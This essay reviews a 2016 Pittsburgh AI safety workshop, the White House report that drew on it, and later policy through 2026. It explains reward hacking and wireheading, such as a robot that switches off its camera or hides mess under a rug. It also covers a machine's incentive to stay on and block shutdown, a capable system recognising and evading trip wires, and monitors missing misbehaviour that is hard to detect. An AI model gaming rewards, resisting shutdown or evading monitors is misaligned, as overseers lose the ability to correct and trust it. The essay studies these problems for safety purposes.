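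Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path, which would be a negative side effect. The designer can subtract points for broken vases but can't list everything breakable. Subtracting points for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That removes the problem with the chairs, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is already carrying something heavy.

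The other result of a wrong objective is reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns more reward by dumping its dirt on the floor and collecting it again. If a designer notices that offices get cleaner as robots use more bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Combining several rewards makes hacking harder, but Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may affect them all together, which is the same weakness as with the two detectors. For example, sweeping dirt under a rug would satisfy both a camera that checks the floor and a person who glances into the room.

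Horvitz also raised an extreme form of reward hacking called wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward. According to the attendee's notes, he believed "reflective analysis" could guard against it, but the notes don't define that phrase.

A designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether a system is meeting it. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away candy wrappers but put aside lost phones. The sure way to check is to ask people if they have lost anything, but they wouldn't tolerate being asked constantly. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. They suggest giving the robot its true reward only some of the time, perhaps 10%, and letting it learn which more easily observed signals predict that reward.

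The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right. A robot has to experiment in order to learn, but it shouldn't experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues' ideas for safe exploration include practising in simulation and copying human demonstrations. Behaviour learned in one place may also do damage in another. For example, a robot that learned to clean empty factory floors might try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues call this distributional shift, and it is the same problem as Dietterich's open world. They wanted a system that usually performs well in new surroundings and detects when it is performing badly.

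### Inferring goals from behaviour

Andrew Moore gave an example of how hard it is to write an objective by hand, according to the attendee's notes. A car may have to decide whether to hit a deer to give its driver a slightly better chance of survival, so its program needs a number for how many deer a person is worth. If hitting the deer lowers the driver's risk of death by one in 100,000, the car should hit it only if a human life is worth more than 100,000 deer. After Horvitz's talk, someone pointed out that the trade-offs people say they want often produce results they dislike.

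With inverse reinforcement learning, people don't have to supply such numbers. The method infers a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. According to the attendee's notes, participants discussed the inverse method extensively as a way of giving machines values.

The robot can learn to protect the vase without being told to, by watching someone carry boxes across the room. Suppose the direct path would knock over the vase, and the person takes a detour that adds three seconds. If the robot assumes that people lose one point per second and w points per broken vase, the detour shows that w is greater than 3. If the person also accepts a detour that adds 20 seconds, w is greater than 20.

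The inference can go wrong because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The person may have been avoiding a wet patch beside the vase. People also make mistakes and have bad habits, so a robot that treated every action as deliberate would conclude that office workers like having old coffee cups on their desks.

Amodei and colleagues saw several uses for the method. It could set a robot's reward once, before the robot starts work. The robot then couldn't influence the reward, but it also couldn't keep learning what people want. They also cited a cooperative version, in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, and its use in keeping a machine from blocking its own shutdown. A machine that is unsure of those goals can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong. They thought practical systems with a rich enough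 model of people were still a long way off.

### Two senses of control

For most of the workshop's speakers, control meant the reliable operation of machines already in use or nearly so, such as returning control of a car to its driver in time. For the few researchers present who focused on the long term, it meant keeping authority over systems that might one day be more capable than the people in charge of them. For example, engineers need to make sure that a factory robot's off switch works, but with a far more capable system they must also ask whether it would stop people from reaching the switch.

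Jason Matheny's four requirements for AI systems closely match four headings in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 article by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The headings are verification, validity, security and control, and Matheny's list has the same order, with "validation" in place of "validity". He may have taken the list from the article, though the attendee's notes don't mention a source. The match doesn't show which sense of control Matheny meant, because the article covers these themes twice. It introduces them under short-term research, where control means meaningful human control over things like vehicles and weapons, and returns to them in a later part on systems that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

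### The dispute

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued that loss of control was worth worrying about. According to the attendee's notes, Mallah said that even a slight error in a system's values, along a single parameter, could lead to a very bad outcome, because the parameters of a learned model don't correspond neatly to what people care about. Mallah also discussed instrumental subgoals, which are steps that help with almost any goal. A cleaning robot can't clean while it is switched off, so staying on serves its objective even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. A system that explores an open world may also discover facts about itself, which Mallah thought could lead to reward hacking or loss of control.

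Amodei accepted that long-term risk was a real subject but thought it was too early to work on it directly. In the attendee's notes, he describes long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk" and recommends starting with the safety of current systems. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that talk of superintelligence can become speculative and imprecise, whereas researchers can already run experiments on reward hacking.

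This approach depends on remedies for today's systems continuing to work on much more capable ones, and the paper gives a reason to doubt that they will. One of its proposals is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone and that raises an alarm if exploited. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and do harm elsewhere. Even if a trip wire caught every misbehaving system in 2016, that would therefore be weak evidence that it would catch such a system.

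Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted researchers to deal with the problems they already had before discussing Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Her talk drew lessons for AI safety from how programmers find and fix software bugs. Moore wanted to keep unintended failures separate from superintelligence scenarios. He was concerned with accidents in the next 12 to 24 months, partly because he feared a public backlash. Both positions depend only on near-term accidents being more certain and engineers knowing how to start on them, so they could hold even if the long-term worry is correct.

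*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* answers the argument from certainty by comparing long-term research to home insurance, which is worth a modest price even though most houses never burn down. It also notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The insurance argument supports some spending on long-term work but doesn't establish how much, so Le Goues and Moore could accept it and still put most of the money into present problems.

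Horvitz took no side on whether the worry was justified. According to the attendee's notes, he called superintelligence the "elephant in the room", which amused the audience, and said that scientists would have to engage with the concerns of the public and of worried experts.

The attendee concluded that almost everyone at the workshop refused to take long-term safety seriously and that none of them seemed to know the research on it. The evidence for this is weak, because the attendee talked with only about twelve people from outside the organisations that work on long-term safety, a small part of the audience. When a reader raised the issue, the attendee admitted not having asked any of them directly and conceded that some may have known the research but kept quiet. The amusement at Horvitz's remark and the lack of questions for Mallah in the panel discussion suggest that the subject was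 unpopular, but they don't show how many people had considered the arguments and rejected them.

By 2026 researchers could look for loss of control in systems already in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch an AI system misbehaving were weakening, some faster than expected. They added that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing independence, will always behave as intended. Agents failed to do so in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

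These incidents fit Amodei's view that researchers can start on the long-term problem by studying current systems. They also make it harder to put off Mallah's question, as Le Goues and Moore wished to do, because agents already act against their developers' intentions. One common safeguard is a monitor, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. A monitor can stop only the misbehaviour it detects, so it becomes less effective as misbehaviour gets harder to detect.

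## What the October 2016 report took from the workshop

The October 2016 report discusses safety and control on pages 32 to 34, right after fairness. In the two discussions, the National Science and Technology Council credits three things to the Pittsburgh workshop: Andrew Moore's argument for testing, a talk by the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a "common theme" that AI needed closer ties to safety engineering. The council attributes the rest to the workshops in general or to written sources, or gives no source for it.

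### The rule on deployment

The safety pages open with the rule that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if the people building it can't achieve "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. Builders must therefore have evidence of safety and can't rely on the absence of known accidents. But the council didn't say how much evidence is enough, what level of risk is unacceptable, or who decides.

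The report's pages on transport put the death rate on American roads at about one per 100 million vehicle miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars did no worse. The council noted that commercial aviation shares data on incidents across the industry and that carmakers had no comparable system. Without shared records of near misses, a company needs more miles to establish that its cars are safe.

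Just before stating the rule, the council reports that AI experts at the workshops named concern about safety and control as one of the main limits on using AI. Carnegie Mellon University had made nearly the same claim on the event's web page before the event. Because the report does not name the experts, there is no way to tell whether the speakers confirmed the claim independently or the council repeated the organisers' premise.

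### Credit for the wrong day

The council describes the contributions of only two Pittsburgh speakers on these pages, Moore and Dario Amodei, and Carnegie Mellon University's programme lists both on the preparatory day. The council treated the two days as one event, and the 17 speakers at the public workshop have almost no visible part in the report. Anupam Datta appears in a footnote. The council credits neither Tom Dietterich nor Eric Horvitz in its passage on the "closed world" and the "open world", although both drew a similar distinction in Pittsburgh.

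The council quotes the five problems from Amodei's paper in full and then sums them up as the question of how to give machines common sense. That summary fits the robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, which doesn't know that outlets are dangerous. But it fits reward hacking poorly, because a robot that covers up a mess may have an accurate picture of the dirt underneath, and more knowledge would only help it hide the mess better.

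MIRI's written comment to OSTP explains the difference with a passage from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A system that optimises a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If the cleaning robot's reward counts dirt and time but not noise, the robot will make any amount of noise to finish a second sooner. Making the robot more capable doesn't fix this, because the reward still leaves out noise.

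### From craft to engineering

The council used Mary Shaw's account of how engineering fields develop to describe what AI lacked. Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had applied the account to software in 1990. A field starts as a craft, in which talented amateurs work by intuition. In the commercial stage, skilled practitioners follow accepted rules of thumb and make goods for sale. In the mature stage, educated professionals add established theory and rigorous methods.

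The council wrote that AI practice could be "as much art as science", and that mature fields are generally better at making predictable and safe systems. In bridge building, for example, a craftsman judges by eye how thick a beam should be, a commercial builder looks up a beam that has held before, and an engineer in a mature field calculates the load and can therefore design a bridge unlike any that exists. Moore's list of bad outcomes is closest to the commercial builder's method, because it collects past and imagined failures without a theory that predicts new ones.

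Shaw's stages describe how older fields developed, and they don't guarantee that AI will develop the same way. Bridge engineers could draw on physics, but nobody in 2016 had a comparable theory of how a trained network behaves in a scene unlike its training data. More practitioners with better habits wouldn't necessarily produce one.

Recommendation 19, one of 23 in the report, is that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". It assigns no task to the government. Recommendation 16, by contrast, is that federal agencies should rely on evidence-based verification and validation when they use AI in consequential decisions about individuals.

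The council also had a source for this idea outside the workshop. In a written comment that OSTP published, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering should be created". The association added that the new field could learn from safety practice in other kinds of engineering, and the council makes the same point just before Recommendation 19. The association also wanted funding for the research, but the recommendation does not mention funding.

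The comment and the workshop aren't independent sources, though. The association's committee wrote the comment in coordination with its president. Dietterich held that post when he spoke in Pittsburgh, and comments were due more than three weeks after the workshop. The comment also mentions "unknown unknowns", one of Dietterich's themes. The same people may well have given OSTP the same idea at the workshop and in the comment.

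### Other comments on safety

OSTP also heard about Amodei's paper from X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, which endorsed the paper's five problems as the right technical challenges, and from MIRI, which recommended it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence pointed out that automated systems can make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can monitor them. The report's safety pages don't cover this problem. The association cited high-speed financial trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" for speed, and suggested that the government consider limits in some settings so that people could keep oversight.

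MIRI collected extracts on safety and long-term outcomes from the comments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed four topics that were ready for research. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were already in Amodei's paper. The others were value learning, in which a system infers what its users want, and interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on systems that learn their users' values. But Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody had quantified.

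### Fear of a backlash

Many participants also wanted to prevent accidents because of how the public would react. According to the attendee's notes, Moore said that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident could make people overlook hundreds of lives saved and lead to a freeze in research. He presented this as the consensus of Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists.

Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. According to the attendee's notes, he said the public ignored the crops' economic and health benefits and focused on a few health incidents, which destroyed trust in governments and growers. Europe never cultivated the crops widely. Grotto concluded that nobody should assume the public will see the benefits of a new technology.

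In the discussion after the talk, someone weakened the comparison by pointing out that European farmers had also feared for their livelihoods, and that automation could provoke the same response from workers. Such opposition comes from a conflict of interests, so neither a good safety record nor the open dialogue Grotto recommended would remove it.

Fear of a backlash is also an unreliable guide to which harms matter. It gives developers much more reason to prevent a fatal crash that makes the news than to fix a biased risk score that affects thousands of defendants with little publicity. It may even lead companies to withhold reports of near misses, which the council wanted carmakers to share.

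### Regulation

One panel in Pittsburgh discussed what the government should do. According to the attendee's notes, nobody was willing to say it should regulate AI designs. The speakers preferred that it guide developers, work with them, and set standards for certification.

How much the last of these would matter depends on whether certification is mandatory. A company can ignore a voluntary standard, but if it can't sell a car without certification, the standard is effectively regulation, though it may test only the result and leave the design to the engineers. The notes don't record which the speakers had in mind.

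The council took a similar position but attributed it to the written comments, reporting a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable. Even MIRI, which worried more than most about loss of control, advised against broad regulatory intervention and asked for technical research. The council proposed starting with the rules that already cover a product, assessing which risks AI adds or removes, and adapting the rules where they fall short.

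Its example of small drones shows how this can work. A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over people. The aviation regulator planned to relax these limits as data showed it was safe to do so. This is close to making a safety case for a restricted use, then expanding that use as evidence accumulates. The approach requires a regulator for the product and a use to restrict. A general-purpose model that writes software, gives medical advice and carries out tasks online has no single regulator of that kind.

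### The verdict on general AI

In the report's opening letter, OSTP's director and the US chief technology officer call it "very unlikely" that machines will match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The main text says general AI is at least decades away and describes this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

Other evidence in the report is less settled. In a survey of AI researchers that the council cites, half thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who held that view and also thought it very unlikely by 2036 would have to place most of that probability in the last four years. The council also cites a review in which technology forecasts of more than ten years were rarely better than coin flips. That should have lowered its confidence in its own 20-year forecast.

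From this the council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument has three premises:

- General AI is decades away.
- In the near to medium term, the right policies are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified.
- The best preparation for extreme risks is to deal with the milder ones already present, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities.

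The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If that premise is true, a ten-year error in the forecast matters little. The premise fairly described what people were asking for in 2016, since MIRI mostly requested research that the council could support anyway. MIRI welcomed the report and quoted its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

But one of MIRI's proposals does depend on whether fears about advanced AI are justified. MIRI wanted incentives for developers to cooperate, because people who are afraid of losing a race cut corners on safety. If advanced AI carries no unusual danger, a race mainly brings the benefits sooner. Someone in Pittsburgh asked John Launchbury of DARPA whether the country should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". According to the attendee's notes, Launchbury answered "fast and secure", which assumes there is no trade-off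 between speed and security.

Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, had challenged the third premise in a comment submitted before the report appeared. Critch argued that machine learning researchers make progress by building something and seeing what happens. That works while failures are small and correctable, but Critch thought it the wrong approach to superintelligent machines and wanted work to start on a theory that could predict their behaviour before anyone ran them. On this view, practice with today's failures could strengthen a habit of trial and error that researchers will need to drop.

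### The milestones in 2026

The council wanted to be warned if the first premise was becoming untrue. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops and related meetings which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching, and the answers fell into three groups. Under Recommendation 10, the council's own AI subcommittee was to watch for these milestones, but its charter ran only to July 31, 2017.

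One answer was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot matching a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. AI has moved a long way towards this on computers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Robots are further behind, and still well short of the council's example. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid.

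Other researchers expected a single method to take over work that had needed several, and this has largely happened. In 2016, language, reasoning puzzles and robot control mostly called for separate techniques. The model that did best with the humanoid, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is a general-purpose language model rather than a robot controller.

The last group named specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. The council imagined a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models now do all of these. A harder test is *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. At release, people could solve every puzzle environment and leading models scored under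 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

AI has reached two of the three milestones and partly reached the third, halfway through the council's 20 years. Policymakers can no longer safely assume that general AI is "decades away", though this progress doesn't prove that it exists, since the best agent still fails on most of the freelance projects.

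The council also warned that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Public test scores may therefore understate progress toward the milestones.

### Safety in later policy

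The clearest continuation of the workshop is *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a plan for federal research that the National Science and Technology Council released alongside the report. Jason Matheny, who spoke at the public workshop, co-chaired the task force that produced the plan, and Launchbury was a member. The plan lists "public discussions at AI-related meetings" among its inputs, along with the written comments.

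The plan's fourth strategy, to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, calls for research on explanation, trust, verification and validation, and defence against attack. It also says trusted systems should be "auditable", the quality Matheny had asked for in Pittsburgh, which it defines simply as meaning that people can evaluate them. The workshop probably had some influence on the plan, since some of the same people were involved in both. But the plan's list of basic safety problems, which includes goals that don't match what the programmer intended, comes from a Defense Department presentation of March 2015, more than a year before the workshop.

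The plan goes further than the report does on long-term risk. It considers systems that might rewrite their own software and calls for research on four protections: checks that a system still follows its designers' original goals, ways to confine it during evaluation, methods for learning users' values, and values that provably survive self-modification. The council's view that superintelligence should have little influence on policy therefore did not rule out research on it.

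The council revised the plan in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) and again in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The 2019 cover letter identifies an eighth strategy, on partnerships, as new and says the plan doesn't set specific research agendas for agencies.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a passage on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA and priority for these subjects in the next national research plan, part of the series that began in October 2016. The reasoning resembles the Pittsburgh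 organisers' premise that doubts about safety hold back adoption, but the passage doesn't mention the workshop.

States have since passed laws governing the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from the news site The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Incident reports would supply the kind of data that the council found missing for cars. That similarity doesn't show that the laws came from the workshop, because aviation had shared such data long before 2016.

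Three proposals before Congress go beyond anything the Pittsburgh panel supported. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer. None was law as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the council's rule on deployment, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power would have to decide how much evidence justifies confidence in a system, a question the council left open in 2016.
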